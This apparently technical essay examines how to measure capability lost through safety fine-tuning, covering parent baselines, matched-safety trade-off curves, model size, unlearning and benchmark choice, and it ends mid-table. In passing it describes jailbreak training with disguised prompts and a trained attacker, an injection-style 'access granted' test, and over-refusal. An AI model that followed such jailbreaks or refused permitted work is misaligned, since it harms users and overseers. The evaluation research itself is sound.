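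Larger models tend to score higher on capability benchmarks. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 48.0, 61.6 and 67.0 on MMLU before any safety intervention. But size gives only an estimate of what a fine-tuned model's parent would have scored, and that estimate can be wrong.

Let P be the parent's score, T the tuned model's and L the larger model's. The loss is P − T. If the tuned model does at least as well as the larger one, so that T ≥ L, then:

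P − T ≤ P − L

If a safety-tuned model matches or beats a larger model on a benchmark, tuning can't have lowered its score by more than the parent model's lead over the larger model, where the parent is the model before tuning. For example, if the parent was 5 points ahead, the tuned model could have lost up to 5 points and still matched the larger model. Tuning can't have lowered the score at all if the parent had no lead.

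| Parent (P) | Larger model (L) | Tuned model (T) | Beats the larger model? | Change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 66 | Yes | −4 |
| 70 | 72 | 72.5 | Yes | +2.5 |
| 70 | 78 | 70 | No | 0 |

The difficulty of the test depends entirely on which larger model the developer picks. If the larger model scores 65, the tuned model still beats it after losing 4 points. If the larger model scores 72, the tuned model can beat it only by improving on its parent. If the larger model scores 78, the tuned model fails even though it has lost no points.

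Beating a larger model shows that the tuned model is competitive, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it. That result is evidence about capability retention only if the developer also reports P, and readers can then measure the loss by subtracting T from P, without the larger model. The larger model can still help readers judge how serious a loss is. For example, a four-point loss looks serious if a model ten times the size is only five points better.

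The ceiling also applies only to the benchmark on which the tuned model won. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But reinforcement learning had lowered the smaller model's scores on public benchmarks.

### Reading published comparisons this way

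On MMMLU, the tuned gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beat its parent model at every effort setting. It still scored 1.9 to 4.5 points below the larger gpt-oss-120b at equal effort, so someone who compared only those two models might wrongly suspect that the fine-tuning had done damage.

Comparing the models at different effort levels would reverse the verdict. The tuned model scores 76.8 at high effort, while gpt-oss-120b scores 74.1 at low effort. But the parent already scored 75.7 at high effort, so tuning could have lowered its score by 1.6 points without putting it behind gpt-oss-120b.

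OpenAI's report also compares the models with GPT-5-thinking, a commercial reasoning model. When the models had to apply several content policies at once and get every label right, the tuned 20b model succeeded 43.6% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 43.2%. OpenAI calls the result "especially surprising" because the safeguard models are so small.

The moderation result is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the model kept its other capabilities, because the parent scored only 32.1% and the fine-tuning had taught this very task. A gain in moderation doesn't limit how much the model can lose on other tasks. In another test, a user message tries to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions of the system message, which should take priority. The 20b model's success rate on this test fell from 63.9% to 51.2% after fine-tuning.

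The first row of the table of invented scores also has a real counterpart in Ma and colleagues' experiments. A parent model with 9 billion parameters averaged 67.85 on general tests. A rival safety method lowered that average to 66.11, but the resulting model still scored higher than a 72-billion-parameter reference model, which averaged 65.00.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) avoids the problem by including the untuned parent model. The paper describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The results list the original Llama model next to commercial GPT and Gemini models, so readers can work out how much capability the model lost in training and see how it compares with its competitors.

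### Why a small parent may already be ahead

Model size often doesn't predict capability well, especially when the models come from different developers or different years. This makes the argument based on comparison with larger models less convincing.

The best-known example is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 with about the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on roughly four times as much text. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* noted at the time that Chinchilla matched or beat Gopher. Bad safety tuning might have lowered Chinchilla's scores by several points and still left them above Gopher's.

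Training methods have kept improving since then. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the improvement with a quantity called capability density:

capability density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Among open base models released since 2023 and tested on five common benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

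At that rate, the best new models would match year-old models about 12 times their size. If a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beats a year-old model with 70 billion, the model it was tuned from may well have beaten that larger model by a wider margin. According to the paper, the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference family, so this is only a rough guide.

Factual knowledge seems to be different. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 could recall. Size alone accounted for about 82% of the variation in their scores, and a model ten times as large scored about 15 points higher. If knowledge per parameter had improved as fast as the Densing Law implies, models of a given size would have gained about 15 points a year. Instead, recent small models recalled no more facts than older models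 of the same size.

The gpt-oss models fit this pattern. At high reasoning effort, the 20b parent came within 5.6 points of the 120b parent on MMMLU. The gap was wider on SimpleQA's factual questions, where the 20b model answered 6.7% correctly and the 120b model 16.8%. It is therefore unusual for a small tuned model to beat a larger one at recalling facts, and when it does, its parent is less likely to have been ahead already. A win in mathematics or coding is less informative, especially if the larger model is old.

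### Restating a loss as model size or computing power

A loss in points is hard to interpret because two points may be trivial on one benchmark and a year's progress on another. Evaluators can express the loss as a difference in model size by testing larger and smaller models from the parent model's family and estimating the size at which an untuned model would match the tuned model's score.

One of the treatments Yin and colleagues tested lowered the MMLU score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 67.1 to 56.9. Untreated Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 48.0 and 61.6. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of size between those two points, 56.9 corresponds to an untreated model with about 2 billion parameters, a quarter of the treated model's size.

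A small loss in score can correspond to a large difference in model size. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters adds only 5.4 points, so a loss of 1.5 points from the largest model would be equivalent to shrinking it by about a quarter. These figures are rough because they come from three models in two separate Llama releases. A more reliable conversion from points to size would require models of more sizes trained on the same data.

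Developers can also express the loss in capability as training compute. Training a dense model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so if every model in a family learned from the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to size. A model that performs like one half as large after safety fine-tuning has then lost the benefit of half its training compute. Canale recommends this measure and says it should allow negative values, because alignment training sometimes raises scores.

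Leike proposes a third conversion, based on the extra computing needed when the model is in use. Suppose the tuned model regains its parent's performance only if it writes two answers to every question and submits the better one. Its running costs have doubled, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is 30%, because the model would have written the first answer anyway. (Leike's post says 40%, apparently counting that first answer as an extra cost.)

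This has the advantage of expressing lost capability as a monetary cost. Leike argues that a tax of even 10% could be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor, while a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. But the conversion works only if the tuned model still finds the right answer some of the time and something can recognize that answer among several, so repeated attempts won't recover a fact the model has lost altogether.

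None of these conversions covers every burden a safety method imposes. Leike also counts two that benchmark scores don't show: development taxes, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate answers, and the delay before a model is ready for release.

### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

Researchers usually develop safety methods on small models because they take little compute to train. If small models lose more capability than large ones, these experiments will overstate how much capability safety training removes from large models. Some evidence suggests that small models do lose more, but the pattern is not reliable enough to assume.

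In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used RLHF to make models of several sizes both helpful and harmless, then compared each with its base model on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. The small models performed much worse after training, a loss the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. The trained models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot tests, except on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

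Bai and colleagues thought larger models kept their abilities partly because they forget less when trained on something new. They also warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

The larger RLHF models outperformed their base versions on zero-shot tests, but this advantage disappeared when both versions were given solved examples. RLHF may therefore have helped in the same way that examples help a base model, by making it clearer what kind of answer is required. If so, the training made existing abilities easier to use, and the few-shot result is the better guide to capability retention. That result still shows no loss at 13 and 52 billion parameters.

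However, ordinary RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of even the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic used different training procedures and mostly different benchmarks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that large models don't always keep their capabilities after RLHF.

#### The training method can matter more than size

The Safety Tax experiment found large losses in 32-billion-parameter reasoning models after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability at all three sizes. The remaining differences were small and did not favor the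 larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved across the tasks, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on both coding benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues tried three forms of safety training on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, and their results show how two methods can behave differently in the same model family. The table shows the change from the parent model's average score on three general benchmarks of image and text understanding.

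| Safety method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter always on | −16.23 | −9.15 | −7.41 |
| DPO | −20.75 | −17.78 | −22.90 |
| Adapter on only when needed | +1.16 | −1.47 | −0.21 |

The always-on adapter damaged the largest model less than half as much as the smallest, whereas DPO damaged the largest model the most. The adapter that switches on only when needed barely changed the average score at any model size, although the small gain at 2 billion parameters includes a 9-point rise on one benchmark and a fall of almost 5 points on another.

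#### Canale's measurements from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Canale's study covers a much wider range, with seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each received the same kind of adapter and the same training recipe. Canale counted how many training examples the model needed before it met a fixed safety target, such as choosing false answers no more than 10% of the time. The results take the form of a power law:

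B(N) = a × N^α

Here B is the training compute needed to correct the model, N is the number of parameters, and a is a constant. If the exponent α were 1, the compute needed would grow in proportion to model size. For risky answers, such as power-seeking ones, Canale found an exponent of 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much compute to correct. For false answers the exponent was −0.05, so the compute needed hardly changed with size.

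These exponents measure how hard the models were to correct, not how much capability they lost. A correction counted as successful only if the model's score on 500 MMLU questions stayed within 2 points of its starting value, and this was the only check on capability. Only the smallest model lost capability during training. It met the target in one of its six runs on false answers and risky answers. When Canale repeated these two tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest model again failed both.

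This supports the view that very small models are fragile, but it doesn't show that the capability loss shrinks steadily from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, because the larger models all passed the same check. The training also changed only a small adapter and stopped soon after the model met its target, so heavier training might have damaged the larger models too.

#### Unlearning at three sizes

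Yin and colleagues' results show most clearly why a small model can be a poor guide. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They tested it on facts about invented people, because forgetting these should not harm the model in other ways. They applied each of 14 published methods to the three Llama models.

Unlearning by itself did little damage to MMLU scores, which stayed within about 2 points of the original in every case but one, an 8-billion-parameter model that fell from 67.0 to 55.3. But training the model on 20 of the deleted examples easily brought the forgotten facts back. Yin and colleagues therefore added a short round of further training, called Margin Calibration, which pushes the model further from the forgotten answers. The table shows MMLU scores before and after this step for the four unlearning methods with the most striking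 results, on a scale where guessing would score 25.

| Unlearning method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 46.8 → 26.8 | 59.7 → 60.1 | 65.8 → 64.3 |
| SAMNPO | 47.5 → 25.6 | 61.7 → 58.0 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| CRNPO | 48.0 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 56.4 | 67.1 → 56.9 |
| JensUn | 47.9 → 44.5 | 61.4 → 42.8 | 66.9 → 23.5 |
| Average loss, all 14 methods | 7.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

At 1 billion parameters, three of the models did little better than guessing after the extra step. Two of the methods used on those models, RMU and SAMNPO, did little harm at 8 billion. JensUn, by contrast, lost 3.4 points at the smallest size and all measured capability at the largest.

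The average loss doesn't fall steadily with model size either. It is smallest at 3 billion parameters, with or without JensUn. Without it, the averages are 8.2, 1.0 and 2.4 points. Losses in points also understate the damage to the smallest model, which began only 23 points above guessing, compared with 42 for the largest.

A research team that tried these combinations on the smallest model to save money would probably have rejected RMU and SAMNPO and kept JensUn. At 8 billion parameters, that choice would have left them with a model that could no longer answer MMLU questions better than chance. Small models help find problems early, but a developer who claims that a released model kept its capabilities needs to have tested it at the size released.

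## Comparing methods at the same level of safety

A training run that changes nothing preserves every capability, so a claim of capability retention means little without a figure for the safety gained. Xie and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on the DirectRefusal examples with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory. Average reasoning accuracy went from 57.8 to 58.0, but safety did not improve. Scores on all three safety tests were exactly the same as before training, with an average of 38.3, so the adapter had apparently done almost nothing.

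Sun and colleagues tried to preserve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's capabilities during DPO by adding 10,000 general examples to the 10,000 safety examples. The resulting model scored 3.29 on SimpleQA, close to the parent's 3.33, whereas DPO on the safety examples alone cut the score to 1.57. However, its StrongREJECT score rose only from 44.83 to 46.89, compared with 63.60 for DPO on the safety examples alone. The added examples preserved factual recall but removed almost nine tenths of the gain in resistance to harmful requests.

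### The trade-off curve

Most safety methods have a setting λ, such as the number of training examples or the learning rate, that controls how strongly they change the model. Each value of λ gives a model with a safety score s(λ) and a capability score c(λ). Plotting capability against safety for many values of λ gives the method's trade-off curve. The curve starts at the parent checkpoint, and capability usually falls as safety rises.

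A single trained model is only one point on its method's curve. Suppose method A gives a model with safety 90 and capability 66, and method B gives one with safety 80 and capability 68. Method B kept more capability, but it also did less. If a shorter run of method A reaches safety 80 with capability 69, then A is the better method at that level. Comparing at matched safety means fixing a target level s\*, finding the setting at which each method reaches it, and comparing capability there:

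tax at s\* = c(parent) − c(method, tuned to reach s\*)

If one model beats another on both safety and capability, testers can compare them without matching their safety levels. But the method that is best for light safety training may not be best for heavy training, so testers should compare methods at several levels of safety.

Training several versions of a model is expensive, but there is a cheap way to get extra points on the curve. Testers can average the weights of the parent and the tuned model in different proportions:

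weights(λ) = (1 − λ) × parent weights + λ × tuned weights

Results with the DirectRefusal dataset show how much the amount of training can matter. Xie and colleagues found that 10 of its examples raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, while 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5. In a separate experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600. So the first few examples produced most of the safety gain, and much of the loss in reasoning accuracy came later. A rival method may therefore beat the 1,000-example model only because that model was trained for too long.

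For a fair comparison, testers should tune each method equally, with the same number of trial settings or the same amount of computing. Otherwise, the new method has an advantage because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Testers should also choose the settings using different questions from those used for the reported results.

### SafeRI and its rivals

Ma and colleagues come close to a matched comparison in their tests of SafeRI, a safety adapter that switches on for eight tokens whenever its detector estimates the risk of an unsafe continuation at above 80%. If the estimate exceeds 80% again during those tokens, the count restarts. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, with the safety score averaged over five benchmarks and the general score over three.

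| Version | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |

SafeRI and DPO reached almost the same safety score, but SafeRI scored nearly 23 points higher on the general tests. The always-on adapter was slightly safer than either but kept less capability than SafeRI. SafeRI's drop in capability was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs that differed only in their random seed (0.59).

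The gap between SafeRI and DPO is large, but it may partly reflect how well Ma and colleagues tuned each method. They give no settings for the DPO run, which gained 2.29 safety points and lost 22.9 general points. A gentler run might have gained nearly as much safety while losing far fewer general points. For SafeRI, they tried several settings and picked the best using benchmarks that also appear in the main results. With a window of four tokens instead of eight, SafeRI's safety score would have been within 0.04 points of the reported one, but its general score would have fallen 2.85 points from the parent's instead of 0.21. The resulting general score, 65.00, would still have been far above DPO's.

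Ma and colleagues also ran three rival methods on the same parent model. Two of them, DTR and IMMUNE, lowered its safety score to 86.14 and 82.32, respectively. A safety method that makes a model less safe probably needs retuning for that model, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods perform when well tuned.

On another parent, Llama3.2-Vision-11B, the two methods reached different safety scores. SafeRI raised safety by 0.78 points and lowered the general score by 0.52, while the always-on adapter raised safety by 2.15 and lowered the general score by 4.61. Without more points on each curve, we can't say how much either method would lower the general score at the other's level of safety.

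SafeWork-R1, a model with 72 billion parameters, has the highest safety score in the study, 90.11. Ma and colleagues treat it only as an external reference because it was trained from a different starting model and its training data are not public, so its scores don't show how much its safety training reduced its capabilities.

### Beating the rival method or matching the parent

Many papers on safety methods claim that the new method keeps at least as much capability as a rival. This is a weaker claim than keeping as much as the model had before safety training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, report results where the two comparisons lead to very different conclusions.

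On-policy consistency training (OPCT) starts with two copies of a model, a frozen teacher and a student that learns. It uses pairs of prompts on which the model ought to behave the same way. To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, the teacher sees the plain request and the student sees the disguised one, perhaps presented as a scene for a film. The student writes an answer, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each token:

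gap = log p(token | disguised prompt, student) − log p(token | plain prompt, teacher)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. Training reduces the gap, so the student learns to answer the disguised request as the teacher would answer the plain one. "On-policy" means the student learns from answers it generates during training. The rival method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), instead fine-tunes the student on answers the teacher generated in advance.

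Han and colleagues tried OPCT on three problems, using three models for each, drawn from the Qwen, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Llama families. One problem was sycophancy, here meaning adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests. OPCT cut the average rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the rival method cut it to 11.2%. Another problem was failing to mention a relevant danger, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. There, OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two models and about as well on the third.

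To test jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker model against each target and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests it had not trained on. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Version | Requests that succeeded | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
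| | OPCT | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Untrained | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | BCT | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

Han and colleagues say that OPCT "matches or beats" BCT on every test, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and the table supports that. On gpt-oss-20b, the OPCT model's IFEval score is almost 52 points above the BCT model's but 12 points below that of the untrained model, meaning the model without this safety training. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" fits the 2.2-point loss on MATH-500 but not the loss in following instructions.

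Qwen3-8B lost more capability, with OPCT lowering its GPQA score by 19.2 points and its MATH-500 score by 21.6. Both methods seriously damaged its MATH-500 performance, and by about the same amount.

BCT's large capability loss on gpt-oss-20b may be due more to its settings than to the method. For jailbreak training, BCT's learning rate was ten times OPCT's, and on this model it made nine passes through the data, compared with OPCT's five. Earlier BCT checkpoints might have been nearly as resistant to attack and far more capable. Heavy training probably doesn't explain all of the loss, though. In the sycophancy experiment, ordinary fine-tuning made only one pass at a lower learning rate, and gpt-oss-20b still lost between 15 and 35 points on the three capability tests. OPCT stayed within about 7 points of the original model.

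The Qwen3-4B results also show that an easy safety test can make two models look equally safe when they aren't. Neither trained version gave a harmful answer on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but against the trained attacker, BCT failed on 16.9% of requests and OPCT on none. To match models on safety, testers need attacks hard enough that at least some succeed.

### Two methods that aim to reduce the tax

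#### Distribution-grounded refinement

Xie and colleagues had a model rewrite its safety examples in its own words, a technique they called distribution-grounded refinement. Fine-tuning makes the text of the examples more probable. Text the model might have written itself is already fairly probable, so learning it should require smaller changes to the weights. With 600 training examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were.

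The fairest test of the technique is on the R1-ACT dataset, where the models trained on the original and rewritten examples happened to get identical scores on each of the three safety tests, averaging 98.4. Weaker safety training therefore can't explain why rewriting removed 58% of the reasoning loss on this dataset.

Safety is less closely matched for DirectRefusal, where rewriting improved reasoning but lowered average safety by about three points. On this dataset, rewriting also raised the larger s1.1-32B's average reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1 while lowering its safety score from 97.0 to 93.9. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of safe answers dropped from 91.6% to 82.0%. Some of the recovered reasoning may come from weaker safety training. Xie and colleagues could find out how much by training on fewer of the original examples until safety falls to the same level.

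#### Orthogonal gradient projection

Sun and colleagues leave the safety examples alone and change the training step. At each step, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to improve the model on the current examples. Their method also calculates gradients on a small set of general examples. It then removes from the safety gradient any part that lies along the general ones:

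g′ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

Here g is the safety gradient, and the uⱼ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the general gradients. Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the general gradient points along (1, 0). The method removes the 3 and adjusts the weights along (0, 4). A small step in that direction improves safety and, to a first approximation, leaves performance on the general examples unchanged.

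The approximation holds only near the current weights, so the algorithm recalculates the general directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO. It uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with the method and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. WildChat here measures how often the model refuses toxic requests.

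| Version | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 44.83 | 16.00 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 3.33 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.53 | 65.80 | 51.94 | 72.14 | 0.53 |
| With projection | 97.14 | 63.60 | 63.96 | 70.64 | 3.03 |

Safety is roughly equal in the last two rows, so this is close to a matched comparison. Projection removed almost all of the 12-point loss on IFEval and most of the loss on SimpleQA, but increased the loss on MMLU.

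After supervised fine-tuning alone, the safety scores don't match. Projection lowered StrongREJECT from 90.48 to 87.37 and raised IFEval from 57.30 to 63.03. To check whether weaker training alone would explain this, we can compare the projected model with one that Sun and colleagues made by averaging the weights of the parent and the ordinary safety-tuned model. The averaged model scored 66.65 on StrongREJECT and 61.74 on IFEval. A straight line between it and the ordinary safety-tuned model gives an IFEval score of about 58 at a StrongREJECT score of 87.37. The projected model scored about five points higher, so projection seems to have improved the trade-off between safety and instruction following.

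The method protects the abilities that its general examples cover. When Sun and colleagues used only the helpfulness examples during DPO, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.94, but it stayed at 3.17 when they used only the truthfulness examples. An ability that neither set represents may get little protection, and benchmarks similar to the two sets will overstate how well the method works.

Sun and colleagues also combine ten safety and capability benchmarks into one figure, the average percentage change from the parent. Ordinary safety training scores +33.98%, although all six scores outside the safety group fell. About 31 of those 34 points come from the WildChat score, which more than quadrupled. Projection raises the average to +42.74%, and about 7.5 points of that increase come from SimpleQA, where the share of correct answers rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the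 average together with the separate results, but only the separate results help in comparing methods at matched safety.

### What the safety score measures

Matching two models on safety works only if the safety score accurately measures how safe they are. The R1-ACT models averaged 98.4 on three safety tests, but about 40% of their answers to BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, were harmful, down from 55.1% before safety training.

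Some safety benchmarks may partly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safetywashing*, and said that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. More recent evidence suggests the problem depends on the benchmark and even on the scoring rule. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on up to 22 models. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe.

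On the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. (A value of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. Two other ways of scoring the same answers still followed MMLU closely, with correlations of 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, and 0.76 for F1, R-Judge's headline score.

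F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Safety training that only made a model label more records unsafe could therefore raise its F1 score without making it better at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

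On other benchmarks, a less capable model can score as safer. AgentHarm measures how much of each requested harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning that damages a model's ability to use tools could raise its AgentHarm safety score even if the model refuses no more often than before. On R-Judge, similar damage would probably lower the safety score. The choice between these two benchmarks can therefore change which method looks better at "equal safety".

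#### When the answers stop making sense

Fine-tuning sometimes damages a model so badly that its answers become incoherent, and automatic judges handle such answers inconsistently. Han and colleagues scored jailbreaks with the StrongREJECT instructions, under which a reply counts as a refusal if nothing in it is relevant to the request. A model that produces only nonsense would therefore get a perfect safety score. This could help explain why the BCT version of gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack but scored 3.5% on GPQA, far below chance. Han and colleagues instead attribute the model's low usefulness to over-refusal. Reading a sample of its answers would help settle the question.

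Other judges make the opposite error and rate harmless replies as unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on four small models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, two of which called for answers of a single letter or word. Some of the resulting models answered harmful questions the same way, for example with a lone letter in reply to a request for dangerous instructions. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, judged many of these replies unsafe. For one Qwen model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose as the text became less coherent.

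Vishnubhotla and colleagues detected the problem by reading the answers and measuring their perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. Testers can do the same with the replies to their safety prompts and report incoherent replies separately from refusals and harmful answers. They can also check the automatic judge against human reviewers, as Ma and colleagues did in the SafeRI study, where the reviewers agreed with the judge on all 100 answers they checked.

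## Choosing the benchmarks

Capability scores can mislead testers, just as safety scores can. A developer who reports that fine-tuning left a model's capabilities intact has shown this only for the benchmarks they ran, so the strength of the claim depends largely on which benchmarks they chose.

A good suite covers the abilities that the model's users rely on, as well as those that this particular training is most likely to damage, even if few users would think to ask about them. Its tests need to be sensitive enough that the score would fall noticeably if the ability got worse.

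### What the common tests measure

Most suites draw on the same small group of public tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | How testers mark it | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick one of four answers to an exam question, across 57 subjects | Check the letter | Trouble writing a coherent answer |
| GPQA | Pick one of four answers to a hard science question | Check the letter | Loss of everyday knowledge |
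| MATH-500 | Solve a competition problem | Compare the final answer | Bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer |
| IFEval | Obey instructions such as a word limit | Run a program that checks each instruction | Wrong or useless content |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write a short Python function | Run the function on test cases | Trouble working in a large program |
| MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Answer an open request, as in ordinary conversation | Ask another model to judge | Factual errors that the judge overlooks |

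(In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, it picks the better of two answers.)

How a benchmark is scored matters as much as its subject. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model's score may not drop even after training has damaged its ability to write a paragraph. Tests of open conversation come closest to ordinary use, but judges tend to favor long, polished answers, so a model can lose points merely for becoming terser.

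### What recent safety papers tested

Two recent papers use a broader range of benchmarks than most. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for the answers they were most confident in, which for harmful requests are usually refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) started from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of about 939,000 examples, and removed the 20% that seemed most likely to weaken a model's safety. The table compares their capability tests with those of three papers from earlier sections.

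| Study | Knowledge and general reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (SafeChain) | – | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench | – |
| Huang and colleagues (Safety Tax) | GPQA | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | – | – |
| Shen and colleagues | BBH | MATH-500, AMC | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
| Han and colleagues (OPCT) | GPQA | MATH-500 | – | IFEval |
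| Reddy and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, MedQA | GSM8K, MATH-500 | MBPP | IFEval |

(BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, AMC a school mathematics competition, MMLU-Pro a harder version of MMLU, and MedQA a set of medical exam questions. Reddy and colleagues also tested for over-refusal.)

All five papers used MATH-500, probably because a program can easily grade the answers. None tested long documents, tool use, multi-step agent work, or performance in languages other than English. An English-only suite would miss the kind of difference that Yoon and colleagues found, where safety training degraded the model more for speakers of some languages than for others.

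Agent work should be tested separately because small losses can compound. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of tasks, but if training lowers that figure to 98%, it finishes only 67%. A one-point loss on a single-step benchmark, which most papers would call negligible, is then a 15-point loss in completed tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but the training may weaken that ability too.

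### Looking where the damage is likely

Testers can often guess which abilities are at risk, because ordinary fine-tuning seems to do the most damage to those least like the training examples. In *Speciality vs Generality*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Galactica, a science model with 1.3 billion parameters, on one set of medical exam questions, then tested it on other medical questions, common-sense questions and open instructions. Its performance fell more on tasks that differed more from its training, and its ability to follow instructions declined sharply. They measured that ability by the probability the model assigned to reference answers, and the other abilities by accuracy, so the losses aren't strictly comparable in size. Still, the result suggests that someone who trains a model on short refusals should test it on tasks that call for long, detailed answers.

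When a safety method removes training data, the removed examples are a good guide to which capabilities the benchmarks should test. Reddy and colleagues found that their filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function, arithmetic word problems, and examples in which a Python program had crashed with an error message. Their suite covers the first two well, because MBPP consists of short Python functions and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems. It doesn't test whether a model can recover when a tool fails, although the filter removed examples of such failures.

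#### Subjects next to the removed knowledge

Unlearning puts different abilities at risk, namely those closest to the knowledge that developers want to remove. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested this with 12 unlearning methods on four models. They tried to remove the knowledge behind WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. To measure side effects, they split MMLU into the subjects adjacent to the removed knowledge (virology, college biology and computer security) and everything else.

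The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of correct answers. ATU hardly changed the model, so its row shows roughly the original model's scores.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | Computer security | Virology | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
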